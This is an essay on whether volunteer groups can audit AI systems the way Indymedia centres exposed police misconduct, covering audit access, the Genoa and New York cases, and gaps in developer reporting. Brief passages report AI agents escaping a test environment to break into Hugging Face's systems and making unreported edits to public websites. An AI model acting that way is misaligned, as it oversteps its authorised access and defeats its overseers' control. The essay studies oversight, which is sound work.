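# Community-run audits of AI systems on the Independent Media Centre model

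## The Independent Media Centre model and the terms of an outside audit

Independent Media Centres (Indymedia) were volunteer-run local news outlets where anyone could publish. The first opened in Seattle in November 1999, as protesters gathered against a World Trade Organization meeting. It let people in the streets publish their own photographs, video and written accounts alongside those of the police and the television networks. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a position somewhat like that of the authorities and broadcasters in Seattle, because they run the tests, keep the records and write the documents on which most users and policymakers rely. Can groups that own no part of an AI system do for AI what the centres did for protests, by testing the system, recording what it does and publishing harms that the company has not reported?

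Outside auditors can assess some harms but not others, because they can generally test a system's outputs but cannot see the company's own records. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers did, but only developers could speak with authority about where training data came from or what content moderation work involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits and found that extra queries and computing power did more than deeper access to improve an estimate of how differently a model treats two groups. Catching a developer that passed off a false answer as the model's own, however, depended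 on seeing inside the model. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results are only a rough guide to commercial systems. A volunteer group will probably do well at showing a repeatable pattern in a system's outputs, but badly at showing how often the harm occurs or what the company knew.

### How a centre worked

The Seattle volunteers expected poor coverage. Evan Henshaw-Plath, a programmer who gave them technical support, recalled in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Promise of IndyMedia* (2024) that demonstrations seemed to get press attention only when there were clashes or property damage. Even sympathetic reporters told the activists they needed a hook. So the volunteers set up a newsroom in a downtown storefront, using $30,000 in donations and a lot of borrowed equipment, and streamed the protests themselves.

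John Tarleton, who reported for the centres, described the website's layout in Nieman Reports' *Protesters Develop Their Own Global Internet News Service*. A newswire ran down the right-hand column, editors picked the best stories from it for the middle column, and the left column held links to other centres.

The newswire used open publishing, which meant that anyone could post a report without prior approval, with sorting and removal done afterwards. US-IMC's *Editorial Policy* (2004) governed the network's site for the United States. Under this policy, a contributor filled in a form, the post appeared a few minutes later, and no editor changed its content. Volunteers could hide a post if it was spam, a duplicate, a threat, racist, plainly libellous or plainly false, but a hidden post stayed readable on a separate page linked from the newswire, so that anyone could see what the editors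 had taken down.

At US-IMC, a member of the editorial group proposed a feature by email, and it appeared in the features column if nobody blocked it within six hours. Anyone already working at a local centre in the country could join the group.

Volunteers argued for years about how much to filter posts. Kidd (2009), in *The Global Independent Media Center Network*, reports that most centres added editorial controls in response to hateful posts, and that the German site held new posts on a separate page until editors had filtered them. Opponents asked who set the filters and who held those people accountable. Leeds Indymedia left up views its members rejected because it thought removing them would make the site resemble the corporate press, though it reserved the right to remove libel and incitement. Sheri Herndon of the Seattle centre described the choice as one between being editors and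 being librarians. A librarian files everything and makes it findable, while an editor vouches for what appears. Anyone who collects public reports about AI systems has to make the same choice, and a group that tries to do both needs to show readers which reports it has vouched for.

Nobody owned the network. Many centres shared servers, code and a page layout, and Kidd describes how each managed itself after agreeing to common Principles of Unity. Cambridge IMC's *Principles of Unity* (2004), a local version, committed the group to non-profit status, consensus decisions, open meetings, a published editorial policy and free software wherever possible. It ruled out "exclusionary 'ownership'" by any one group. People earned a say in decisions by contributing work. The network spread on these terms to more than 150 centres in some fifty countries by 2004, but most later closed.

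The centres did not claim to be neutral. April Glaser, who wrote for the Tennessee centre, says of its volunteers in *Another Network is Possible* (2019), "We were reporting with an agenda." An agenda need not disqualify an auditor. Footage of a police charge shows the same thing whoever holds the camera, and a test of an AI system can be just as independent of the tester's views if the tester publishes the exact inputs, outputs and method, so that a hostile reader can rerun it.

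### Who examines an AI system, and from where

A developer is the company or body that builds an AI system and controls its internals, logs and documentation, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. When a developer tests its own system, this is called first-party evaluation. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, limits and risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations the company carried out before release and concludes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. Readers get this verdict and an account of the tests, but not the full logs.

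Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone independent of the developer. A non-owner auditor is a person or group that does this without owning the system, working for the developer or holding a contract with it. Such an auditor may not use the model at all. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and checkable the documents are.

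A counter-audit is an examination of a system by someone who does not own it, published to check or contest the developer's claims or omissions. The best-known example, which predates chatbots, is the news organisation ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts ProPublica's argument that the tool produced racially unequal rates of false positives, meaning people it marked as likely to reoffend who did not.

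Some scholars would not call this an audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but note that by convention "audit" refers to work by examiners engaged for the purpose, usually to a set standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise requires formal access to the system, and calls outside work without it "critical third-party audits". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead counts auditors as third-party only if they have no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues list the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility's assessment of Facebook's entrance into Myanmar as a third-party audit, but it fails this contract test because Facebook engaged the non-profit. The contract test is more useful for a comparison with Indymedia,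 because the centres' distinguishing feature was that nobody they reported on could tell them what to leave out.

Most auditors who don't own the system they are testing have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the system's internals. A volunteer who asks a chatbot for career advice a hundred times, changing only the name of the person asking, is doing a black-box audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which adds the logs, standing instructions and tool records of a system in use, and white-box access, which adds the trained model and the data and process behind it. Vadlamani and colleagues place civil society groups and ordinary users at the black-box level, trusted outside auditors at grey-box and a company's own teams at white-box. Some developers, however, release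 their models for download, which lets anyone with adequate hardware, including volunteers, look inside the model, though not at the developer's records of how people used it.

### Three neighbours of the counter-audit

In a commissioned audit, the developer pays or admits the examiner and agrees the terms, so the examiner gains access but gives up some control. Raji and colleagues warn that a company which controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work, and cite an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model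 involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A counter-auditor would not have been bound by these terms, but would not have had access to OpenAI's offices either.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws to it. The company decides what counts as a flaw, and often when or whether the finder may speak publicly about it, so a bounty differs from a counter-audit even when the finder is a complete stranger. Bounties work best for security holes that the company wants to close, and poorly for harms that it disputes or profits from.

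In whistleblowing, an employee discloses what the company already knows, usually with documents and at personal risk. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Outside testing could not have revealed those warnings. A counter-audit can show that a system does harm, but showing that the company knew about it takes a whistleblower, a court or a regulator.

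### What "not reported" can mean

A harm can be missing from a developer's public reports for one of three reasons:

1. The harm is unknown to the developer.
2. The developer knows of it but has not made it public.
3. The developer has told a regulator but not the public.

The most natural harms for outsiders to look for are those the developer does not know about. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after release, as users find new purposes for a product and the world changes from what it was when the training data was collected. Even an honest and careful company cannot catch all of these behaviours in testing before release. Auditors who report such a harm are accusing the developer only of missing something, and the developer may well welcome the report.

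When a developer knows about a harm and stays silent, an outsider can find the harm but usually has to infer that the developer knew. In August 2026 researchers discovered that AI agents had made thousands of edits to a German programmers' wiki. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the activity had dropped to zero on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down". If so, the company had known for about two months, though this is only a reasonable guess based on a gap in a log. OpenAI told Reuters that it had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents.

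Outsiders cannot tell a harm reported only to a regulator from one reported to nobody. After the wiki story broke, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had answered the European Union while stonewalling Congress, according to Fortune (2026). The exchange did not establish whether it had. The public also cannot assume that a regulator has been told. California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk outside of testing. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report. An outside group that suspects a report exists should ask the regulator for it, since further testing will not reveal it.

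### From noticing a harm to getting an answer

Exposing a harm requires noticing it, verifying it, attributing it, publishing it and obtaining a response. The centres were strong at noticing and publishing, but an AI auditor needs to do all five.

Harm was easy to notice in Seattle because hundreds of volunteers were out with cameras and notebooks. To notice harm from an AI system, someone has to run tests, search public places for traces or persuade users to come forward.

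The centres had trouble verifying posts. In 2010 a post on the Bristol newswire named an activist as an undercover policeman. Bristol IndyMedia's *Verifying articles on this site* (2010) explains that the volunteers did not promise to check every fact, but were likely to hide or delete uncorroborated damaging claims about individuals. They had checked this claim through "networks of trust", contacting people they trusted who could vouch for it or for someone else who could. They admitted that this method becomes less useful as the chain grows longer. An AI auditor can often do better by repeating the test. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so a count over several hundred runs, with the date, model version and wording, is much stronger evidence than a single screenshot. Strangers can also check the count without having to trust anybody.

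Attribution means showing which system and which company produced the behaviour. A uniform identifies a police officer on video, but text on a web page or an automated decision sent by letter carries no such mark. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but had not traced most of the new cases to any company. Even when the product is known, the firm that sells it may have built it on another developer's model, and either may be at fault.

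Open publishing fits least well at the stage where auditors release their findings. US-IMC let volunteers hide posts that were "obviously" false. That rule catches crude fabrications, but a mistaken test result rarely looks obviously wrong. The two columns of the old website suggest a solution. Unverified reports could go on a newswire, marked as unverified, and move to the features column only after someone else has reproduced the findings. Some findings should stay off an open newswire, at least at first, because people could use them to make a system misbehave.

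US-IMC's policy did not ask contributors to put an allegation to the police force or company concerned, but for an auditor the response is evidence. When the developer of COMPAS answered ProPublica, it argued that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which defendants with the same risk score should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. People who read only ProPublica's findings would have missed this disagreement about standards. Vadlamani and colleagues take the dispute as a warning that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if nobody has settled the standard beforehand. A response can also be an action, and Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the recall or redesign of deployed systems.

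### Public streets and private sessions

The comparison with Indymedia has a weakness that no audit method can remove. Protests happen in public, so many people can film the same event, and viewers can compare the volunteers' footage with the evening news. Most AI use happens in private sessions between one person and one system. The developer may have records of millions of these sessions, while volunteers have only their own and any that other people choose to share.

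Testing partly solves this problem, because a tester can reproduce the event as often as needed. But a test shows what a system will do when a tester asks, not how many people have encountered the same behaviour in ordinary use. The Independent Media Centre model fits better where AI systems act in public, such as when agents write on public websites or driverless cars use the streets. Elsewhere, auditors depend on users who share their conversations. A shared transcript is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can edit the text or leave out earlier instructions, and the developer is best placed to confirm the original.

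## What the Independent Media Centres exposed and why most of them closed

Volunteers with cameras helped discredit police accounts of two large protests, in Genoa in 2001 and in New York in 2004. The local Independent Media Centres did not do this alone, as allied groups shot or found some of the most important footage. The footage mattered because prosecutors and courts acted on it. Most of the centres had closed or become inactive by 2014, and police pressure explains only a small part of that.

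### From Seattle to a worldwide network

The Seattle volunteers expected their website to last only as long as the protests. One of them put a laptop, a camera and a wireless modem in a backpack and streamed footage of police using pepper spray, tear gas and stun grenades. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the site reached more than a million people. Volunteers could therefore reach a large audience without the broadcasters, but the audience figure doesn't show that their footage changed what the authorities were prepared to admit.

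Ana Nogueira, who founded New York's centre in 2000, recalled that activists first imagined temporary spaces for covering big protests and soon decided they needed permanent ones. Estimates of the network's peak differ. Columbia Journalism Review gives some two hundred centres, while Giraud (2014), in *Has radical participatory online media really ‘failed’?*, cites an earlier scholar's figure of over 170 in the mid-2000s. Giraud also compared lists of active centres from three years:

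| Region | 2004 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 56 | 24 |
| Europe | 37 | 66 | 29 |
| Latin America | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| Canada | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Asia | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Oceania | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Africa | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 175 | 68 |

The 2010 column comes from the network's own list, which included some sites where nobody had posted since the mid-2000s, so the real peak was probably lower than 175 and may have come earlier. The 2014 figure of 68 may also be too high. When Giraud sorted the sites by how often people posted, only 51 were still active, and 20 of those had at least one post a day.

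### Genoa, July 2001

The city of Genoa had lent two neighbouring school buildings to groups protesting against the G8 summit. Demonstrators slept in one, the Diaz-Pertini school. The other, Diaz-Pascoli, housed a press unit, a team of lawyers and, on the third floor, the Indymedia centre. Police stormed both schools around midnight on 21 July.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cestaro v. Italy* (2015) recounts what the Italian courts established. Officers punched, kicked and clubbed people who were lying in sleeping bags or holding up their hands. Arnaldo Cestaro, the 62-year-old who brought the complaint, was sitting against a wall with his arms in the air and suffered a broken arm, leg and ribs. Police arrested all 93 occupants for conspiracy to commit damage and destruction. That night a police spokesman attributed the blood in the building to injuries from clashes the previous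 day. The next day the police showed reporters two Molotov cocktails supposedly found in the school and a uniform supposedly cut in a knife attack.

Hamish Campbell of Undercurrents, an Oxford film group that worked alongside Indymedia, filmed the raid from the roof of the Pascoli building. *The Genova G8 Diaz trial* (Beard, 2006), a report for Indymedia UK, describes how the film was shown in court. The film shows officers ramming the gates with a van and repeatedly beating Mark Covell, an Indymedia volunteer, as he lay in the street. The police had claimed that a "heavy hail of objects of every kind" met them at the school. Their lawyers answered that the video did not show the whole building. The trial court found that the recordings showed nobody throwing large objects, although it thought people had probably thrown coins and bolts. The appeal court found no proof that the occupants had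 thrown anything.

Covell survived and, according to a Guardian feature republished by Common Dreams (2008), helped the public prosecutor, Enrico Zucca, whose team analysed 5,000 hours of video and thousands of photographs. The feature argues that without this work the police might have escaped blame and secured false convictions. The Daily Mail had falsely claimed on its front page that Covell helped mastermind the riots, and took four years to apologise and pay damages.

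Video did not settle everything, however. Other evidence came from police officers and forensic tests, and volunteers could not have supplied it. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, a deputy police chief named Pasquale Guaglione recognised the Molotov cocktails as bottles he had found in a hedge elsewhere in the city hours before the raid. Forensic tests on the officer's jacket and vest contradicted the knife story. Statewatch later reported that a police commander, Michelangelo Fournier, broke his colleagues' silence in court in 2007.

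The courts acquitted all 93 occupants. In 2010 the appeal court convicted seventeen officers of providing false information and nine of causing bodily harm. Italy's highest criminal court upheld the false information findings in 2012 and wrote of a "disgraceful whitewashing operation", but by then the time limit for punishing the injuries had run out. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that the police had tortured Cestaro and ordered Italy to pay him 45,000 euros, according to Euronews' *Italy criticised for G8 protest torture* (2015).

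### New York, August 2004

New York police arrested 1,806 people during the 2004 Republican National Convention. Dennis Kyne was the first to face a jury. An officer testified that police had to carry Kyne, squirming and kicking, down the steps of the public library. Dwyer (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Videos Challenge Hundreds of Convention Arrests* that a documentary film-maker's tape showed Kyne agitated but walking, with the officer nowhere in sight. The prosecutor dropped all charges the day after the testimony.

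By April 2005 the courts had finished 1,670 of the convention cases, and 91 percent had ended in dismissal or acquittal. This figure overstates the effect of the recordings. A follow-up article, *Another Convention Arrest Is Undercut by a Videotape* (Dwyer, 2005), noted that more than 1,100 people had accepted a deal in which prosecutors would drop the charge if the person stayed out of trouble for six months, so nobody had to examine those arrests. A better measure is the roughly 400 cases, a little over a fifth of all arrests, in which defence lawyers and prosecutors said recordings showed that the person had committed no crime or that the charge could not be proved.

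Most of those 400 cases came from three stretches of street where police and civilians had both filmed. The tapes showed marchers following one senior officer's directions until another official ordered their arrest, so a single good tape could clear everyone on the block. NYCLU, a civil liberties group, told the district attorney about one such tape from a march near the World Trade Center site, and Free Press reports that video led prosecutors to drop charges against 227 people there.

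I-Witness Video, a volunteer project separate from the Independent Media Centres, pulled the material together, collecting hundreds of tapes for defence lawyers in partnership with the National Lawyers Guild. Eileen Clancy, a member of the project, told Democracy Now! in *NY Law Enforcement Caught Doctoring Video of RNC Arrests* that Indymedia had gathered useful footage from its own contributors and passed on copies.

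Clancy's best-known find was a police tape. Alexander Dunlop, who said he had been on his way to buy sushi, faced charges that included resisting arrest. The police video that prosecutors gave his lawyer contained nothing that helped his defense. Clancy then found a fuller copy that showed Dunlop calmly approaching an officer and submitting to arrest. Someone had cut both scenes from the lawyer's copy. Prosecutors dropped the case and blamed the cuts on a technician's mistake.

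The police had a fair reply to some of this. Their spokesman, Paul Browne, said that a tape often misses part of the sequence of events, and Dwyer observed that the footage as a whole showed little explicit violence by police. Video also helped convict some defendants. Browne complained that many civilians with cameras had stood near a violent attack on a plainclothes officer, but none had given police their footage. Volunteers chose what to hand over, just as the prosecutors' office did, so a court that saw only the volunteers' selection would also have had a partial record.

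### Raids, subpoenas and a ban

Centres that embarrassed the authorities, or published people who threatened them, also had to worry about their own records. In October 2004 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtained hard drives from servers in Britain that the American company Rackspace managed for Indymedia. The loss affected about 20 of the network's sites, most of them European. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to unseal the paperwork. In 2005 a judge released part of it, which showed that the US government had asked only for log files, not whole drives.

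In January 2009 an administrator of the network's US site received a grand jury subpoena for the internet addresses of everyone who had visited on one day the previous June, with an order to keep the demand secret. The site had no such logs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation disputed the demand, and prosecutors withdrew it within a month. Giraud reports, however, that in 2010 activists learned that a server behind Indymedia UK had been storing users' addresses. The collective running the site defended this as protection against government attacks, but the logs could also have exposed its contributors.

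Germany went further and banned a centre. On 14 August 2017, weeks after violent protests at the G20 summit in Hamburg, the interior ministry issued an order against linksunten.indymedia, which activists in the south-west had started in 2008. The ministry regarded the site as a hub for violent left-wing extremists, and posts on it had included instructions for making Molotov cocktails. The German civil rights organisation GFF explains in *linksunten.indymedia* that the ministry relied on the law governing associations, treating the website as the work of a club that it could dissolve.

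The Federal Administrative Court dismissed a challenge by five people affected by the ban (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2020), though *German investigations dropped Indymedia platform was not a criminal association* (2022) notes that the judges never decided whether the ban was lawful. The Constitutional Court then refused to hear their complaints, according to *Constitutional complaints from those affected by the linksunten.indymedia.org ban not accepted* (2023), a statement from the complainants' lawyer, Anwaltskanzlei Adam.

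Nearly all the criminal cases failed, but the site stayed banned. Prosecutors investigated eleven people, dropped the cases in 2019 and returned the equipment and money. After a static archive of the site appeared in 2020, police raided five people in Freiburg and seized almost 200 storage devices, most of them encrypted. heise online's *Justice setback* reports that prosecutors abandoned that case in May 2025 and that a Karlsruhe court later ruled the raids unlawful. Police had also searched the home of a radio journalist who had only linked to the archive. A court acquitted the journalist, and the Constitutional Court found the search unconstitutional, according to heise online's *Link to linksunten.indymedia*.

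The pressure continues. In July, Rath (2026) reported in *Linksradikale Onlineplattform* that the interior ministers of Germany's states want the national site, de.indymedia.org, shut down as well. The site was still publishing in October, when a contributor, ANIKA (2026), wrote in *Solidarität mit Autistici/Inventati* that the United States had declared an activist hosting service a global terrorist threat in August and that the service closed in September. This is one partisan's account on an open newswire, but if it is right, about 10,000 blogs lost their host, a larger version of what happened to Indymedia's sites in 2004.

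### Why most centres closed

Most centres closed without government intervention. Spammers and abusive posters exploited open publishing. Spam swamped the sites in Texas and Rochester, and Chicago's volunteers turned open publishing off. Giraud, drawing on work by the scholar Uzelman, writes that there was also trouble in the Vancouver volunteers' meetings. The collective was so reluctant to exclude anyone that it would not deal with sexism among its members, and women left. Uzelman argued that volunteers had confused a resource open to all with one that its users govern together.

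Rules meant to keep the network democratic could also stop it from growing. Activists in Cairo applied to open a centre during the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Under the consensus system, any member of the international working group could block an application, and one member blocked this one because the Cairo group's page did not list the Israeli centre. The Israeli volunteers took Cairo's side. The application then stalled again because no existing member offered to be the required helper. "We would have liked to have Indymedia up and running," one of the Egyptians wrote, as the group prepared to occupy Tahrir Square again.

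Money caused similar trouble. In 2004 the centre in Urbana, Illinois, had a chance at a Ford Foundation grant, but accepting it required the agreement of the whole network. Argentina's volunteers refused because they believed the foundation had supported the Pinochet regime in Chile, and they feared losing the trust of the groups they worked with at home. Their objection was reasonable, but the rule let one centre block funding for another on a different continent.

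Meanwhile the volunteers were tiring. Baltimore, Pittsburgh and Buffalo disabled publishing for lack of time and resources, and London and Hungary ran short of editors. April Glaser, the former Tennessee volunteer, listed among the causes of decline burnout and the fading of the protest movement the centres had formed to serve. *What killed Indymedia?*, based on interviews with people who started the Australian centres, groups those centres' difficulties under decentralisation, open publishing, the political climate and the rise of commercial social media.

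Social media took over the function that had set the centres apart. Evan Henshaw-Plath, the Seattle programmer, became one of Twitter's first employees and adapted Indymedia's live feed there. By 2013, Ceasefire's *Indymedia* was asking whether movements still needed the model. A volunteer in San Diego recalled that the local Occupy protesters chose Facebook, Twitter and Livestream over the Indymedia site, and that very little of what they posted remained easy to find, a loss for anyone trying to build a case years later.

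These causes are hard to separate, but the one large exception, Argentina's site, helps. It had the same open newswire and competition from Facebook, yet it carried more than 20 posts a day in Giraud's survey, the most in the network. Unions, squatters, teachers and neighbourhood groups supplied its stories and had a continuing use for it. Centres that depended on summit protests lost their contributors when the protests dwindled.

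### A failure, or a model that lasted

In 2009 the media theorists Lovink and Rossiter called Indymedia a failure. Giraud thinks this an exaggeration, since the network's own count was still high a year later, but accepts that a steep decline followed. Giraud defends Indymedia by pointing to what later movements took from the centres. The Occupy camps of 2011 had media tents, email lists and consensus meetings of the kind that Indymedia volunteers had developed. *Indymedia Legacies* (2022) looks for similar influences in Brazil and Spain, while noting that scholars and activists had observed inequalities inside a network that prided itself on direct democracy. In later work Giraud and Wright borrow the idea of a "displaced mediator", something that sets off the forces that later displace it, which describes Indymedia's relation to Twitter rather well.

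Victor Pickard and Todd Wolfson told Columbia Journalism Review that Indymedia remains the most promising recent model for grassroots community journalism, though both had earlier documented its faults. Pickard found that consensus by email led to inaction or gave a few people undue weight, and Wolfson argued that volunteers had turned one idea of democracy into a fixed set of rules. Their main example of success is the Urbana centre, which developed differently from most of the network. It registered as a non-profit, bought the city's old post office in 2005 and lets about half of it to tenants, whose rent provides around 70 percent of its income. The centre has run a campaign that cut the cost of prison phone calls, and its public meetings helped to persuade the city council to hire one new police officer instead of funding a three-million-dollar expansion.

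Urbana shows that a centre can last, but one survivor with a valuable building is weak evidence for a general model. Much of its success also comes from local organising rather than from exposing officials' lies. Fenton (2020) is more pessimistic about the whole field, writing that there are more radical media outlets than ever, but the established media still dominate and protest has left elite power largely unaffected.

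The centres' survival matters less for exposure than this debate suggests. The Genoa centre was a temporary office in a borrowed school, but the tape had to last, and a few people had to be willing to keep working on it.

### When exposure worked

The recordings were most useful for rebutting specific claims about events caught on camera. They were much less useful for showing who had given the orders. Zucca could not prove a chain of command, so some senior officers escaped trial over the Diaz raid, and no Italian politician had to explain what part the government had played. Common Dreams quotes Zucca's report that no official admitted to holding a substantial command role.

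Having many cameras, and keeping copies out of reach of the people filmed, also helped. Eamonn Crudden, one of twelve people who travelled from Ireland to Genoa, told Murphy (2001), in *The Revolution Will Be Televised*, that the group had shot about 40 hours of footage on five or six cameras and had agreed beforehand to contribute to the Indymedia centre. Tapes stored in one place were an obvious target. During the raid on the Pascoli building, police made journalists stop filming, seized cassettes covering three days of protest and removed or damaged the lawyers' hard disks. The trial court accepted that officers had entered the wrong building by mistake, but the higher courts concluded that the police had gone in to find and destroy evidence of what they had done across the street. Campbell's film survived because he and a colleague had hidden tapes and stayed on the roof.

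Raw footage then needed people who knew what a court would want. I-Witness Video held workshops to teach about 200 volunteers to film for legal use. Many tapes still had no index or time markings, which made cuts hard to spot. Clancy found the edits in the Dunlop tape only by playing two copies side by side on separate monitors. She had met Dunlop and kept looking for footage of him after a first search of the group's own tapes failed.

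The volunteers also needed someone who could force the other side to produce its records. Clancy had the fuller police tape because prosecutors had given it to a defence lawyer in another case, as the law required. People who test a company's AI system seldom have a similar right to its logs. Open publishing did less than the centres' reputation suggests. Campbell's film of the Diaz raid was first shown publicly at the trial in January 2006, four and a half years after he shot it.

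Even with film, a prosecutor and a court, identifying the person responsible could be slow. The Genoa judges complained that the police had not cooperated effectively and that prosecutors had received old photographs of the accused. It took seven years to identify one especially violent officer, although he was filmed during the raid and had a recognisable hairstyle.

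## What developers report about their systems and what they leave out

The film from Genoa was useful in court because the police had made specific claims that it could contradict. People who examine AI systems from outside often have no such claims to test. Developers write at length about what their models can do, but most release reports do not evaluate bias, privacy or the treatment of workers who label data and screen harmful content. New laws do little to fill these gaps, because they mainly cover severe incidents, which developers report to officials. However, developers have disclosed some serious failures that outsiders could hardly have found.

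### How much developers say about social harms

Reuel and colleagues compared developers' release reports with later sources, mostly by outsiders, and scored the evaluations in them from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A 0 meant that the document contained no evaluation of the subject. A 1 meant a vague statement that the company checks for a problem, a 2 meant results without a clear method, and a 3 meant an evaluation described fully enough for a reader to understand or repeat. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. Pairs of them scored 390 items independently and agreed exactly on 85 percent.

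Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. For each subject, the table gives the share of release reports with no evaluation and the number of scores the researchers recorded for outside evaluations. A paper that tested ten models on one subject would add ten scores.

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation | Scores for outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
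| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 release reports, or 8.06 percent, covered data and moderation labour, and the researchers found no outside evaluation of it. Auditors cannot find out what a company paid the people who labelled its training data by sending prompts to a chatbot. They might find out by interviewing those people, which is closer to what Indymedia's reporters did than to any software test. Energy use is also hard to check from outside. To estimate it, outsiders need to know how much computing the developer used and where, and some computing providers will not give even the zip code of their data centre.

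Google's release reports scored 1.30 on average, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, while the three xAI models in the sample scored zero on every subject. Some evaluations also came too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after the model's release.

Reporting on environmental impact has clearly fallen. Release reports averaged 2.25 on this subject in the third quarter of 2022, though that quarter had only four models, and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The evidence on bias is more mixed. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its latest, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. But the average for all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, its highest since early 2023.

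### Why developers leave things out

In autumn 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, seven at companies or non-profits and three at universities or a civil society group. An employee who designs models at an American company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped people adopt the product, if they affected business figures or "if regulation forces us". Another employee, at a company in Canada, said that the environment had become a sensitive subject, so companies afraid of looking bad "just don't report anything".

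Sensitive content received the most attention. A university researcher suggested this was because businesses already treat toxicity as a corporate risk, fearing that an abusive chatbot would damage their reputation. A chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to some groups is less likely to cause a scandal, because nobody can see the difference in a single conversation.

Some omissions have a more innocent cause. Interviewees complained of too few staff and of the time it takes to design a new evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues think that privacy and labour go unreported partly because reliable methods are lacking. This explanation is not very convincing for labour, since a company can find out what its contractors pay, and the researchers themselves list published standards for judging such work, including the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles. Leaving out environmental impact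 looks even more like a choice, because developers used to report it.

### How fair the comparison is

The scoring treated omitted subjects differently for the two groups, so the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 doesn't by itself show which group does better work. Each release report received a score on all seven subjects, with a 0 for any it left out. Outsiders' work seems to have been scored only on the subjects it addressed, so leaving out energy use didn't lower the score of a paper about bias.

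The published tables allow a rough correction. Release reports averaged about 0.56, and about two-thirds of their scores were zeros, so the nonzero scores averaged about 1.7. (The overall figure of 0.77 is higher because it must include evaluations that developers published later.) An average of 1.7 is still well below 2.64, but more than half of the gap at release comes from developers reporting nothing rather than describing tests badly.

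The choice of sources also favoured the outsiders. The researchers searched for papers that evaluated models on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, then added public leaderboards and papers that team members knew about. Peer reviewers expect a full account of the method, and a full account earns a 3, so the 2.64 mostly reflects academic work. A volunteer group's blog post would probably not have entered the sample, and nobody knows how such posts would have scored.

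A high score does not mean that a finding is true, because somebody could earn a 3 by describing a badly designed test in great detail. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether evaluations were present and well described, not whether they were sound. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR, an independent testing group, because those cover subjects like biosecurity, so a company with a low score may still publish a great deal about dangerous capabilities.

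The basic finding holds despite these objections for six of the seven subjects. In a statistical model that allowed for provider, country and year, the odds of a higher score were about nine times lower for developers on financial cost and about a hundred times lower on unequal performance. Reuel and colleagues write that the gap holds on all seven subjects, but they had no outside work on labour to compare, and their main estimate for that subject is close to zero and very uncertain.

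Outsiders also leave gaps, because they mostly test famous models and less popular ones get little scrutiny from anybody. A small group might add more by examining a little-studied model with enough users for its faults to matter than by running another bias test on ChatGPT.

### What the transparency index adds

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which companies build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the model's effects on society. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little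 reason to aim for a high one.

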